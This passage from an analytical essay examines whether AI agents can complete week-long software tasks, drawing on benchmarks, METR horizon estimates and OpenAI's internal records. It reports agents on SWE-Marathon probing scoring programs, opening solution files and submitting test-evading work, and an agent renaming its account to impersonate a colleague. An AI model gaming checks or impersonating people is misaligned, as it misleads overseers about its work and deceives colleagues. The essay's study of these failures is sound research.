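*SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports much less impressive results. None of the 13 tested combinations of model and scaffold succeeded in more than 30% of its attempts. The benchmark has 20 tasks, and experts estimate that each would take a person 40 to 400 hours, or at least one working week. Each combination attempted every task five times, for 1,300 runs in all.

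Eight of the tasks resemble MirrorCode. One is to port Kubernetes, a large system for managing servers, from Go to Rust, and another is to write a C compiler. Five involve building working copies of products such as Slack and Excel. Another five are machine learning projects, and the last two are optimization problems.

| | MirrorCode at launch | SWE-Marathon |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 25 existing programs to rebuild | 20 projects of several kinds |
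| Estimated human time | 2–17 weeks for gotree, weeks to months for the hardest | 40–400 hours |
| Limit per attempt | 1 billion tokens for most programs, no time limit | 2–10 hours |
| Feedback during the work | the original program and about two-thirds of the tests | some visible checks on most tasks |
| Final marking | identical output on every test | stricter hidden tests, speed requirements, checks for cheating |
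| Best result | 56% | under 30% |

Both benchmarks tested Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, so better models don't explain the higher scores on MirrorCode.

#### Do the two results conflict?

The MirrorCode and SWE-Marathon results conflict less than they appear to from the headline numbers. Without the small programs, Claude Opus 4.7's success rate on MirrorCode may be as low as 27%, which is close to the best results on SWE-Marathon. Desai and colleagues also chose their tasks partly for difficulty, so scores on them will be low whatever the general state of the technology.

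The time limits matter too. Claude Opus 4.7 needed 14 hours for gotree, which is more than even SWE-Marathon's longest limit. But more time would have helped only some of the failed runs. Desai and colleagues used GPT-5.5 to classify 526 failures that were the agents' own fault, from about half of the tasks. In 42% of these failures the submitted code didn't work, and in 31% the agent ran out of time. Even if 31% of the best combination's failures were also timeouts, and all of those runs would have succeeded with more time, its success rate would have been only about 52%.

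That is a very generous assumption, because many of the long runs had already gone wrong. One agent issued the same command 877 times in a row. With Anthropic's scaffold, Claude Code, the success rate was 42% for runs with the least repetition and 3% for those with the most. When Desai and colleagues compared attempts at the same task, the 20% that used the fewest tokens succeeded 11% of the time, and the 20% that used the most succeeded 8% of the time. Stuck agents use more tokens, so this doesn't prove that higher limits would be useless, but it's a reason to doubt that the limits caused most of the failures.

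A more important difference is how easily the agent can find its own mistakes. In MirrorCode it can run the original program, compare the outputs and see exactly where its version is wrong. An agent that is copying Slack has to handle crashes and several connected servers, and a second AI agent then tries out the interface as a user would. The run gets the lower of the two scores, so good code with a broken interface fails. Nearly all of the 526 classified failures showed signs of inadequate checking, and better local tests might have revealed the fault before the agent submitted its work. (Those failures don't include the product copies.)

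Low scores on tasks of 40 to 400 hours also don't rule out a one-week horizon. Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 40 hours, and its chance of success falls with task length as slowly as on METR's curve for Claude Opus 4.6. On a task of 126 hours, the geometric midpoint of SWE-Marathon's range, it would succeed about 34% of the time. A 30% success rate at that length would correspond to a horizon of roughly 30 hours. The comparison is rough because SWE-Marathon's tasks may not cluster around the midpoint and METR's tasks are of a different kind, but it suggests that the best agents of mid-2026 had a horizon close to, but still under, a week on SWE-Marathon's tasks.

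#### Agents that tried to cheat

In 13.8% of the SWE-Marathon runs, the agent took at least one step towards reward hacking, such as probing the scoring program or opening a file with the solution. In 10.2%, or 132 runs, it submitted work built to get around the tests. The checks caught all 132, and none counted as a success. If they had all counted, the average success rate would have been ten percentage points higher.

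GPT-5.5 submitted a cheat in 26% of its runs and Claude Opus 4.7 in 0.5%. Desai and colleagues call these figures a lower limit because their audit only finds cheating that leaves a trace. A report that an agent finished a week-long project is therefore much weaker evidence of its ability if nobody checked how the agent passed the tests, particularly with a model that cheats as often as GPT-5.5.

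### What a long run costs

The median SWE-Marathon run used 7.6 million tokens, and the longest used 877 million. Models wrote only about 0.5% of all the tokens. Nearly all the rest was earlier material, such as instructions and command output, which the scaffold sends to the model again at every step. This repeated processing is the main reason long projects are expensive.

There is little evidence on week-long tasks partly because the tests are expensive. A single run can cost hundreds of dollars, and Desai and colleagues put a full round of tests at tens of thousands. According to Epoch AI, many older benchmarks spent $1 to $10 per task, even when a person would have needed weeks. This low spending may have made agents look worse than they were.

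These sums are small compared with wages, though. The 19-day run cost less than half of an engineer's weekly pay of $6,000. An employer could pay for many failed attempts and still save money, as long as finding the successful one is cheap. MirrorCode's tests identify it automatically, but on most projects someone would have to read the code.

The cost of running the same tasks has risen with some newer models and fallen with others. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.5 cost three times as much as GPT-5 on the same MirrorCode tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 cost a third as much as Claude Opus 4.1.

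### Larger projects with some human help

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, ran the most ambitious trials. In Redwood's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), he describes giving agents two software projects that would each take 3 to 30 person-years. He used his own scaffold to coordinate several agents, and they completed what he judges to be 3 to 12 months of useful work on these projects.

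One result matched or nearly matched a large commercial program in some respects, but it had bugs and lacked some features. The other was impressive but mostly worse than the best open-source program of its type. Both had low-quality code. Greenblatt doesn't say what the projects were, so nobody else can check his estimate of the work involved.

His own part was small. He spent one to two hours writing guidance on goals, measures of progress and tools, much of which he could reuse for other projects. As the agents worked, he reminded them of their priorities, told them to keep going when they thought they had finished, and asked them to clean up the code. He thinks 15 minutes of human advice every day or so would have helped a lot, since many of the agents' mistakes were obvious even to someone who barely knew the project.

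Greenblatt attributes the agents' success to their ability to check their own work. An agent first writes a set of tests and then improves the program until it passes them. If it makes a bad decision, a test eventually fails and the agent tries something else, so a single mistake rarely ruins the project. Several agents can write tests independently, which reduces the risk that all the tests contain the same error.

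The method works much less well when the hard part is finding a good idea. Greenblatt's agents did months of work on one kind of task, but he also used much the same setup to try to improve a piece of AI research that was already highly optimized. There, the agents made between a few days' and a little over a week's progress, mostly by trying small adjustments, and they were bad at choosing which ideas to pursue.

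Greenblatt used these and similar cases to estimate that on 1 March 2026 the 50% horizon for easily checked software tasks that need few new ideas was between a month and several years. He puts that horizon at around 20 times the one on METR's suite. Twenty times METR's 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 is 240 hours, or six work weeks, near the bottom of his range. His estimate assumes that the agents may spend as much as a person would cost. For a month at $150 an hour, that is about $25,000, far more than any single run described above cost.

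This estimate is a judgement based on a few projects, not a measurement. MirrorCode gives it less independent support than it seems to, because Greenblatt used some of the benchmark's unpublished results to make it. His other evidence includes a C compiler that Claude wrote almost entirely on its own. People are more likely to talk about projects like that when they succeed, so the failures in MirrorCode and SWE-Marathon are especially useful.

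Another very large project, the port of Bun, a program for running JavaScript, from the language Zig to Rust, came to 535,496 lines and took 11 days, with one engineer supervising the agents. The number of lines is a poor measure of difficulty. MirrorCode lists a tool that only selects and reorders the columns of a table at 87,000 lines, more than five times as many as gotree. The supervision is also hard to ignore, because if the engineer worked eight hours on each of the 11 days, it would have taken 88 hours, or more than two work weeks.

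### Would such a project meet the forecast?

In the most successful cases, the agents had an exact specification of what the finished program should do. Gotree and Bun already existed, and a C compiler has to follow a published language standard. The agents could also test their work easily and as often as needed. An engineer with a vague request from a customer has neither advantage.

These projects also split into parts fairly easily, and METR doesn't count a bundle of independent jobs as one long task. Gotree has about 40 commands. If an engineer could write each one separately, a two-week project would amount to 40 two-hour jobs, well within reach of agents in early 2026. But the commands share data structures that someone has to design and keep consistent, so rebuilding gotree is harder than 40 short tasks, though probably easier than a single problem that takes 80 hours. Greenblatt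 makes the related point that software is much harder to build in small steps when it runs many processes at once or depends on sophisticated algorithms.

Whether a project had human help is easier to judge. METR allows none, so the gotree runs qualify but the port of Bun doesn't. Greenblatt's projects come closer to qualifying than the port does. The guidance he wrote at the start is a detailed set of instructions, and a scaffold could automatically send a reminder to keep going. But he also corrected the agents' priorities, which takes someone who has looked at the work. His projects therefore fail the test if it is applied strictly, although a few reminders are a tiny contribution to several months of work.

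Using many agents at once shouldn't disqualify a project. The forecast is about whether a person has to do the work, and no person does when a group of agents divides up a job, tests the parts and puts them together. Using more agents only raises the cost, and a project like gotree cost a few hundred dollars, which is low enough that a large increase would be acceptable.

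## How reliably must an agent finish a week-long task?

METR's figure of about a work week for GPT-6 Astra is probably a 50% horizon. Its 80% horizon is likely about one working day. To finish a week-long task 80% of the time, an agent would need a 50% horizon of at least five weeks. At METR's reported pace, agents would not reach that until spring 2027.

### Horizons at 50% and 80%

The GPT-5 figures come from *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a forum post that relays METR's results. The 80% figure for Claude Opus 4.6 follows from METR's March analysis.

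| Model | Suite | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | TH1 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 5.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | TH1 | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 10.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | TH1.1 | 12 h | about 1 h 10 min | about 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | TH1.1 | at least 16 h | 3 h 6 min | at least 5.2 |

The 50% horizon more than doubled from GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.5, while the 80% horizon grew by two minutes. Some forum commenters took this for the start of a slowdown, but the 80% horizon then rose 2.7-fold between Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview.

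The ratios above ten are probably too high, because failures on very easy tasks flatten METR's curve and widen the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons. METR found that reasonable alternative curves raise recent models' 80% horizons by up to 100%. When it used the same slope for every model and adjusted for noise in the task lengths, Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of 7 hours 51 minutes and an 80% horizon of 1 hour 30 minutes, a ratio of 5.2. Nguyen and Fithian also found that success rates barely change between task lengths of 2 and 30 minutes, so a tiny change in the success rate greatly changes any horizon in that range, including Claude Opus 4.5's 80% horizon of 27 minutes.

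The ratio for Claude Mythos Preview could be too low, because its 50% horizon is a lower bound. A ratio of about 5 is therefore reasonable but slightly optimistic for converting one horizon into another.

### What an 80% requirement does to the date

For METR's logistic curve, METR gives the conversion from the 50% horizon *h* to the horizon at any success rate *p*:

horizon at *p* = h · (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

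At 80% the bracket equals one quarter, so a ratio of 5 means the slope β is about 0.86 (with natural logarithms in the curve's formula). A flatter curve has a larger gap between the horizons.

At Claude Mythos Preview's ratio of 50% horizon to 80% horizon, an agent needs a 50% horizon of just over 200 hours to have an 80% horizon of 40 hours. Growing from a 50% horizon of 40 hours to that level takes 2.4 doublings, or 8.5 months if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months and nearly 17 months if it doubles every seven. If GPT-6 Astra had a 50% horizon of exactly 40 hours in early September 2026, agents would reach an 80% horizon of 40 hours in May 2027 at the faster pace or in January 2028 at the slower one. With Claude Opus 4.5's ratio, the wait would be about one year at the faster pace or two years at the slower one.

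Neither Faisal nor Newsroom America gives an 80% horizon for GPT-6 Astra, but Claude Mythos Preview's 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes is a separate starting point that doesn't depend on the ratio. It is also better measured than that model's 50% horizon, because METR's suite has many more tasks near three hours than near sixteen. Reaching a 40-hour week would take 3.7 doublings. Counting from May 2026, when METR published the result, the 80% horizon would reach 40 hours in June 2027 or mid-2028, depending on how fast it doubles. To reach it by the end of 2026, the horizon would have had to double every 64 days.

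### The half-life model

Toby Ord proposed a simpler way to convert between success rates in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). A long task consists of many steps, and a mistake at any of them can end the attempt. If the risk is the same for every minute of human work, an agent's success falls with task length in the same way that a radioactive substance decays:

chance of success = 0.5^(t/H)

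*H* is the 50% horizon, which in this model is the agent's half-life, and *t* is the task's length in human time. Doubling the length squares the chance of success. An agent with a 40-hour half-life has an 87% chance of getting through each day of a five-day task, because 0.87⁵ is about 0.5. To finish the week 80% of the time, it would need a nearly 96% chance of getting through each day.

The model predicts that an agent's 80% horizon is 0.32 times its 50% horizon. At every success rate above 50%, it predicts a longer horizon than METR's curve does. The table applies both the model and METR's curve to an agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours.

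| Required success rate | Horizon on a METR curve with a ratio of 5 | Horizon with a constant failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40 hours | 40 hours |
| 80% | 8 hours | 12.9 hours |
| 90% | 3.1 hours | 6.1 hours |
| 95% | 1.3 hours | 3.0 hours |
| 99% | 12 minutes | 35 minutes |

The measured ratios don't fit a model with a constant failure rate. Kwa and colleagues found ratios of 4 to 6, and every ratio in the first table is above 5. Agents fail short tasks more often than the model implies and complete long tasks more often.

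OpenAI's records of its own research show the same pattern. In October 2026, its agents succeeded on 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Tasks of four to eight hours are about twice as long, so the model predicts a success rate of 46% × 46%, or 21%, but the agents succeeded on 35%. In March, they had succeeded on 23% of the shorter tasks and 13% of the longer ones, compared with the 5% the model predicts for the longer tasks.

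### Does the risk change as a task goes on?

One explanation is that an agent's risk of failure falls as it gets further into a task, perhaps because it makes most of its serious mistakes while still working out what to do. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) describes how this explanation gained support. Gus Hamilton fitted a more flexible survival curve to METR's data, with a shape parameter that equals 1 when the failure rate is constant and is below 1 when the rate falls. The best models scored between 0.6 and 0.9, which makes their 50% horizon about 3.5 to 6.6 times their 80% horizon. People scored near 0.37. Ord then withdrew his hypothesis, writing in 2026 that agents "probably don't have a constant hazard rate."

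Zhao shows that the curve can't support this conclusion, because it averages over tasks of different difficulty. In an invented example, an agent has a half-life of 160 hours on half its tasks and 10 hours on the other half. Its failure rate never changes during a task, yet its average success rate falls to 80% for tasks of 6.7 hours and to 50% for tasks of about 30 hours, a ratio of 4.5. Nearly all its successes on the longest tasks come from the easier half, so the average falls slowly. OpenAI's records contain such differences in difficulty, with its agents succeeding on 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models.

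Repeated runs of the same task give more information. If each task has a constant failure rate, even one that differs from other tasks' rates, four straight successes on a task are as hard as one success on a task four times as long. The task length at which an agent has an even chance of four straight successes should then be a quarter of its ordinary 50% horizon. An analysis by Merlet Echavarría, which Zhao cites, found that this length was only about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary horizon on METR's two suites. For an agent with a one-week (40-hour) horizon, that would be about 17 hours instead of 10.

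Repeated runs therefore agree with one another more than the constant-rate model allows. This may be because the risk of failure rises as a task goes on, the opposite of what Hamilton's fit suggested. Or it may be because human time is a loose measure of difficulty, so that an agent finds some ten-hour tasks easy and others impossible. Zhao's estimates for five leading models on TH1 also point to one of these explanations, but on TH1.1 the result depends on how METR obtained the human times. Settling the question would take experiments that measure performance on the same task at several lengths.

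### Long tasks compared with their parts

Another test is to break a long job into stages and measure how often the agent completes each one from a clean start. Peng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Benchmarking the Residual* that a low success rate on long tasks proves little unless it is compared with the rate these stage results predict. An agent that makes each of four independent repairs 80% of the time should complete all four 41% of the time. If it completes them only 10% of the time, doing them in sequence has made the work harder. Perhaps the agent's earlier edits damaged the code, or it lost track of the goal in a long record of commands.

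Two benchmarks that Peng and colleagues discuss suggest that this often happens. One of them, ChainSWE, has 304 bugs from 54 software projects, arranged in 100 chains. Agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs when they started each one from a correct version of the code, but only 36.5% when they had to build on their own earlier changes. These are averages per bug, so the drop isn't just due to needing several successes in a row. Of the 663 failures after the first bug in a chain, 318 were on bugs that the same agents could fix from a correct starting point.

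SWE-Milestone tests agents on 98 stages of development from seven projects. Agents scored about 80% or more when they attempted the stages separately, but at most 38% when they worked through them continuously. One agent's score on the machine learning library scikit-learn dropped from 93% to 21%. Part of this drop could be ordinary compounding across stages, but nobody has yet multiplied the separate scores along each chain to predict how large that effect should be.

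If these results carry over to a week-long task, Ord's model is too simple in assuming a constant 87% chance of success each day. An agent that starts at 87% on Monday and loses three percentage points each day because of flaws in its earlier work would finish the week only 35% of the time. Tests of separate one-day tasks would miss this decline. METR's long tasks would include it, because the agent has to work with its own earlier mistakes, but TH1.1 had no task longer than 30 hours.

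### When a 50% success rate is enough

A 50% success rate can be good enough when attempts are cheap and someone can tell which ones succeeded. In an invented example, an agent's attempt at a week-long job costs $500, and checking the result takes an engineer four hours and costs another $600. If the attempt fails, the engineer does the job herself for $6,000. With one attempt per job, the average cost is $4,100, nearly a third less than without the agent. At an 80% success rate, it would be $2,300.

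A second attempt would lower the average cost to $3,150 if it had an independent 50% chance of success. But agents tend to fail the same tasks every time. Nguyen and Fithian found that in 83% of the sets of repeated runs in METR's data, the agent either always succeeded or always failed, compared with about 60% if the runs were independent. GPT-5, for example, always failed about a third of the tasks near its horizon. If it has a 50% chance per attempt on the third where its results were mixed, five attempts raise its overall success rate from 50% to only 66%, and more attempts could never raise it to 80%.

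With that pattern, allowing a second attempt in the example brings the average cost to $4,150, slightly more than stopping after one. If an automatic test replaces the engineer's check, the second attempt saves only $250. Knowing in advance which jobs the agent can do would be more useful. An employer who could identify the one-third of jobs that the agent always completes would have a fully reliable agent for those jobs, though its measured horizon would be the same.

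#### Mistakes that nobody notices in time

The calculation changes if nobody checks the work. If a faulty result does $20,000 of damage, the $500 agent must succeed more than about 73% of the time to be cheaper on average than a $6,000 engineer who never makes mistakes. If the damage is $200,000, it must succeed more than 97% of the time. A prototype and a payment system can therefore require very different reliability even if both take forty hours to write.

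Mistakes also do more damage when they come to light late. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, traced the origin of the error in 95 failed runs by groups of cooperating agents. The median error occurred 18% of the way through the run, and the median delay before it became visible was 67% of the run's length. In a 40-hour project with the same pattern, the agent would make the error near the end of Monday, and it would become visible on Friday morning.

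In 72% of the failed runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, but the agents usually ignored it. Restoring a saved copy of the agent's own state would have been enough to recover in only 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that the agent would have followed again. Most of these runs were attempts to answer research questions, often in a few dozen steps or fewer, and an AI model annotated them, so the percentages may not apply to week-long engineering projects.

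Restarting also can't undo what an agent has done to other systems. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner," sent the question to someone else and waited 81 turns for a reply. Deleting the agent's memory of this would still have left the account with the wrong name.

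METR's success rates include little of this kind of risk. Witkin points out that METR acknowledges very few of its tasks are "punishing," meaning that a mistake has serious consequences. An agent can often notice a mistake, correct it and still get full marks. Its success rate would probably be lower on a week-long task where the first serious mistake is final than on one that takes a person just as long but allows corrections.

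### Why there are no 99% horizons

A 99% horizon would be the useful figure for work where a failure would do serious damage, but METR doesn't publish one. Kwa and colleagues could not confidently measure even a 95% horizon with their data. To be 95% sure that an agent succeeds at least 99% of the time on tasks of a given length, a tester needs to see it complete about 300 varied tasks of that length without a failure, and TH1.1 had 228 tasks across all lengths.

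The tasks would also have to be almost perfect. If one task in 50 has a broken scoring program, an agent that never makes a mistake scores 98%, so it has no 99% horizon at any task length. METR adds that the tasks would have to be very short, which makes them harder to design and to time people on. In its March analysis, METR cites research suggesting that people also fail trivial tasks about once in every 100 to 200 attempts.

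Because the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend. On the curve where the 50% horizon is five times the 80% horizon, an agent with a 40-hour horizon at 99% would have a 50% horizon of about 8,300 hours, or four years of full-time work. Growing from a 40-hour horizon at 50% to that level would take 7.7 doublings, or 28 months at METR's reported pace. If the failure rate were constant throughout a task, it would take 22 months.

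## Do the test results carry over to an engineer's ordinary work?

Companies' records of their own work show agents much further from handling a week of work than METR's tests do. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had begun to release a month earlier, reportedly had a horizon of about a work week on METR's new suite. OpenAI's records are the best available evidence that test results overstate what agents can do in an ordinary job, because the tasks came from people who needed the work done.

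### OpenAI's figures and how it got them

Since March, the estimated success rate had doubled from 23% on tasks of two to four hours and risen from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. In September, OpenAI explained that an AI system, which it calls an "agentic classifier", sorts researchers' requests into successes and failures wherever there is evidence of how the work turned out. Task length is the estimated time a human would have taken.

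OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, which could make its reported success rate much too high or too low. Suppose the classifier labels 30 of 100 tasks as successes, 35 as failures and 35 as unclear. The reported success rate is 46%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 30% to 65%. Unclear cases are probably common in work that needs a colleague's judgement, so leaving them out makes the recorded work look more like a test suite than it really is. Naam notes in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that OpenAI updated its method for the November report, so its treatment of such cases may have changed.

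The November rates are for tasks that agents completed on their own. That is a demanding standard for everyday requests, since a researcher may type two lines and expect to fill in the rest later. In the September data, a person intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. An engineer who corrects an agent once during a day-long job still saves most of the day, even though the agent didn't do the job alone.

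Success also varied widely by kind of work. Some figures in the table come from OpenAI's own summary. The others come from the November report, by way of TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Some categories may overlap.

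| Kind of work | Success without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building training and evaluation environments | 29% |
| Writing code for running and serving models | 25% |

The jobs that most resemble software engineering are in the lower half. Task length may explain some of the difference, if writing code for a serving system usually takes longer than checking on a training run. But a forecast about engineers should give more weight to the 25% and 43% than to the 79%.

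#### Did the agents improve, or did the requests change?

OpenAI warned that changes in which tasks researchers delegate to agents may explain part of the rise, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026). As a hypothetical example, if agents succeed at 70% of easy requests and 20% of hard ones, increasing the share of easy requests from 6% to 52% raises the average success rate from 23% to 46% without any improvement in the agents.

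The real shift was surely smaller, but some of it went in that direction. Between January and August, the use of agents at OpenAI grew notably for technical help and for monitoring runs, the two kinds of work with the highest success rates. Researchers also began to delegate longer and higher-level tasks, which would lower the average. The published figures don't show which effect was larger. They also leave out the work that researchers never gave to an agent, which presumably includes much of what they expected it to fail at.

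#### What the rates imply for a week

Two success rates are enough to draw the kind of curve METR uses, if the midpoint of each range represents the whole range. On a logarithmic scale, the midpoints are about 2.8 and 5.7 hours. The horizons below come from this calculation, not from OpenAI.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
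| Chance of success on a 40-hour task | 2% | 13% |

The 50% horizon for October is the most reliable of these estimates because it lies within the range of the data, while the 80% horizons and the estimated chances of completing a 40-hour task lie far outside it. Still, an agent that completes 35% of day-long tasks is unlikely to complete half of the week-long ones. If the pace from March to October continued, the 50% horizon would double about every five months and reach 40 hours in mid-2028.

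In September, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. On the October curve, an agent finishes a three-day task about one time in six. The claim is consistent with that curve only if "can carry out" means that the agent sometimes succeeds or that a person helps it.

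### Gaps of 33 and 41 times

Naam uses company records like these to argue that the well-known charts of AI progress are badly misleading about real work. He puts the horizon at 80% success at 16 minutes inside OpenAI and about 9 minutes inside Google, which published a similar chart when it released Gemini Argon. Benchmark scores imply horizons 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's.

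Multiplying the company figures by the gaps gives the benchmark side of the comparison, which is nearly 9 hours for OpenAI and a little over 6 for Google. These are not METR measurements. They come from the rule of thumb of five points on Epoch's capability index per doubling:

new horizon = known horizon · 2^(points gained / 5)

By this rule, the horizon doubles every five points, so a model that scored 7.5 points higher than Claude Mythos Preview, whose horizon is 3 hours 6 minutes, would have a horizon of about 8 hours 45 minutes. That is 33 times OpenAI's 16 minutes. The rule could easily be wrong for the newest models. If a doubling took ten points, the same model would have a horizon of 5 hours 13 minutes, about 20 times OpenAI's figure. Claude Mythos Preview's measured horizon, which involves no extrapolation, is already 12 times OpenAI's 16 minutes and 21 times Google's 9 minutes.

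METR's November result suggests the rule was roughly right. If GPT-6 Astra has a 50% horizon of 40 hours, its 80% horizon should be about 8 hours, which is close to Naam's benchmark figure for OpenAI. So the way he reconstructed the benchmark figures can't be the main cause of the gap.

#### The company side is more fragile

An 80% horizon means little if one request in five is contradictory or depends on a broken tool, just as a few faulty tasks would rule out a 99% horizon on METR's suite. Naam has therefore adjusted OpenAI's figure upwards to account for ambiguous tasks, unsolvable tasks and tool errors.

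The size of that adjustment matters. With no adjustment, the curve through OpenAI's two October rates gives 16 minutes at 80%. If a tenth of the tasks were impossible and were excluded from the rates, it would give 26 minutes. If a fifth were impossible, it would give 44 minutes, and the gap would shrink from 33-fold to 12-fold. Naam says this uncertainty doesn't change his overall conclusions much, and a 12-fold gap would still be large.

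At 50% success, the comparison is less delicate. METR's 40 hours against the 2 hours 13 minutes from OpenAI's records is an 18-fold gap.

#### An insider's hours

METR's hours measure how long a task takes someone new to the project. If OpenAI's estimates are instead for its own researchers, who already know the code and the machines, the two sets of hours aren't directly comparable. Naam objects that the gaps he finds are much larger than the tenfold difference he allows for expertise, but dividing them by ten leaves a factor of only 3 for OpenAI and 4 for Google. Messier requests and the need for occasional help could plausibly explain the rest.

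Judging by METR's comparison of maintainers and contractors, a task that takes a contractor 40 hours might take a maintainer between 2 and 8. The 50% horizon from OpenAI's records is about two hours, just inside that range. METR's 40-hour figure and OpenAI's two-hour figure could therefore describe nearly the same ability, but the comparison covered only four small bug fixes, which isn't enough to establish that they do.

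This explanation supports METR's measurement but not the forecast in its everyday sense. If work that METR counts as a week takes an insider only a morning, then an agent with a one-week horizon is still far from doing an engineer's ordinary week of work.

#### Is the gap growing?

Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict. The two-rate curves also show slow growth at 80%, where the horizon rose by only about 30% between March and October, but at 50% it grew 2.6-fold. METR's reported doubling time of 3.6 months implies 3.9-fold growth over the same seven months, so the gap widened about threefold at 80% but only by half at 50%.

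Agents at OpenAI seem to have become much better at long tasks without becoming reliable at short ones. This could be a real weakness of the agents, but it would also happen if a steady share of requests was unclear or impossible. Such requests limit success on short tasks most, and better agents still couldn't complete the impossible ones.

### Clean tests and messy work

Witkin objects that METR's tasks are unrealistic, and lists five differences from real work that METR acknowledges. The tasks are scored automatically, and mistakes in them rarely have serious consequences. None involves working with or against other agents, and few require the agent to economise on a limited resource. The environment usually changes only when the agent changes it, whereas an engineer's colleagues keep editing the same code all week.

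Kwa and colleagues broke these differences down into 16 "messiness factors" and scored every task of a minute or longer on them. No model succeeded more than 30% of the time on the messier half. Witkin sees a strong case for treating this as METR's main result, since the messier tasks are closer to what engineers do.

The 30% is badly out of date as a measure of what agents can do, because it describes the models of early 2025, the best of which had a 50% horizon of about an hour. The growth rate is harder to dismiss, because Kwa and colleagues found that success improved at a similar pace on messier and cleaner tasks. If messiness makes a task as hard as a clean one four times its length, agents would reach a given length of messy task two doublings later, or about seven months at METR's latest pace. That delay would be enough to make this forecast fail, but the trend would still be informative.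 However, a program can score even METR's messier tasks, so they can't show how well agents do work that no program can judge.

The way people choose benchmark tasks creates another bias. In a January note on the limits of time horizons, METR (2026) explains that its researchers mostly write tasks that models can't do yet but may manage within one or two years. Researchers are less likely to write tasks that look hopeless, so a suite tends to contain the kinds of work where models are about to improve.

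The same note reports that horizons in mathematics are fairly similar to those in software, but 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require using a computer by sight, partly because models perceive images poorly. If that ratio still held, an agent with a 40-hour horizon in code would have a horizon of 24 minutes to an hour when it had to click through an interface. Most weeks of engineering include both coding and visual computer use, and failing at the visual tasks can keep an agent from finishing the job.

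METR also mentions a result from SWE-Lancer, a benchmark built from paid freelance programming jobs. The price of a job should roughly reflect the hours it takes, but OpenAI found that price didn't correlate with a model's success rate. METR doesn't explain this result in its note. If the length of a freelance job doesn't predict how hard it is for an agent, a horizon in hours is of little use for predicting which freelance jobs an agent can do.

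#### Narrow and familiar tasks

The forum post *How to game the METR plot* points out that the older suite had only six samples in the two-to-four-hour range, mostly from cybersecurity contests. It suggests that this may be why Claude 3.7 Sonnet had no successes in that range. A developer could therefore lengthen its model's measured horizon by training on such contests, without making it any better at an engineer's other work. The post doesn't show that anyone did this. Such training would have less effect on the horizon measured with later suites, which have more long tasks.

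Witkin adds that models may have seen some of the answers. About 34% of the tasks in HCAST, the collection behind most of METR's longer tasks, have public solutions. He identified 35 of the 46 HCAST task families in the 2025 suite and found that 11 had public solutions and another 10 used public tasks. By his count, there was therefore some risk that a model had memorised part of the work in almost two-thirds of the families he identified.

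In March, METR checked whether memorisation of public tasks had affected its results. Leaving those tasks out barely changed most models' horizons, and METR found no sign of memorisation in the exception, Claude Opus 4.6. The check doesn't cover private tasks whose solutions resemble something on the internet. But engineers also look things up, and much of their ordinary work is a variation on problems that others have already solved publicly.

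### Would anyone use the code?

Code can pass automatic tests and still not be good enough to use. METR found that maintainers rejected about half of the agents' code changes that had passed such tests. An agent with a one-week 50% horizon passes the tests on half of week-long tasks. If we take the rejection rate at face value and apply it to every task length, that agent would produce a usable week of work only a quarter of the time. Even an agent that passed every test would produce usable code only half the time.

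Counting every rejected change as a failure is too harsh. Maintainers also send back code that people wrote, and in ordinary work a rejection usually comes with comments. The author fixes the naming or adds a missing test, and the change goes in the next day. The forecast depends on how long the repair takes. If it takes twenty minutes, the agent has done nearly all of the work, but if the design is wrong, someone may have to start again. The rejection rate alone doesn't distinguish between these cases.

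Research software is a good example of the extra work. The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software but can't judge if the science is right* describes a report by OpenAI and academic partners on eight projects, mostly in biology. In one of them, agents rebuilt a program of more than 20,000 lines that matches fragments of genetic material to their place in a genome. The new version gave the same results as the old one for 99.8% of 10,000 test fragments from yeast. In another, a new program that combined 15 quality checks cut the running time on a large dataset from over 15 hours to 15 minutes.

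These results are impressive compared with what an engineer does in a week, though research groups directed the work. But the agents could not reliably determine whether their output was scientifically correct. In the yeast test, about 20 of the 10,000 fragments (0.2%) differed, and someone who understands the biology has to decide whether those differences are harmless. Much of the researchers' effort moved from writing code to checking it.

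### Tasks that call for judgement

METR tried to test judgement directly in the suite that Kinniment and colleagues introduced in November. In one task, models had to design new evaluations of AI systems, which METR's researchers scored. Newsroom America reports that the staff considered none of the designs useful. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

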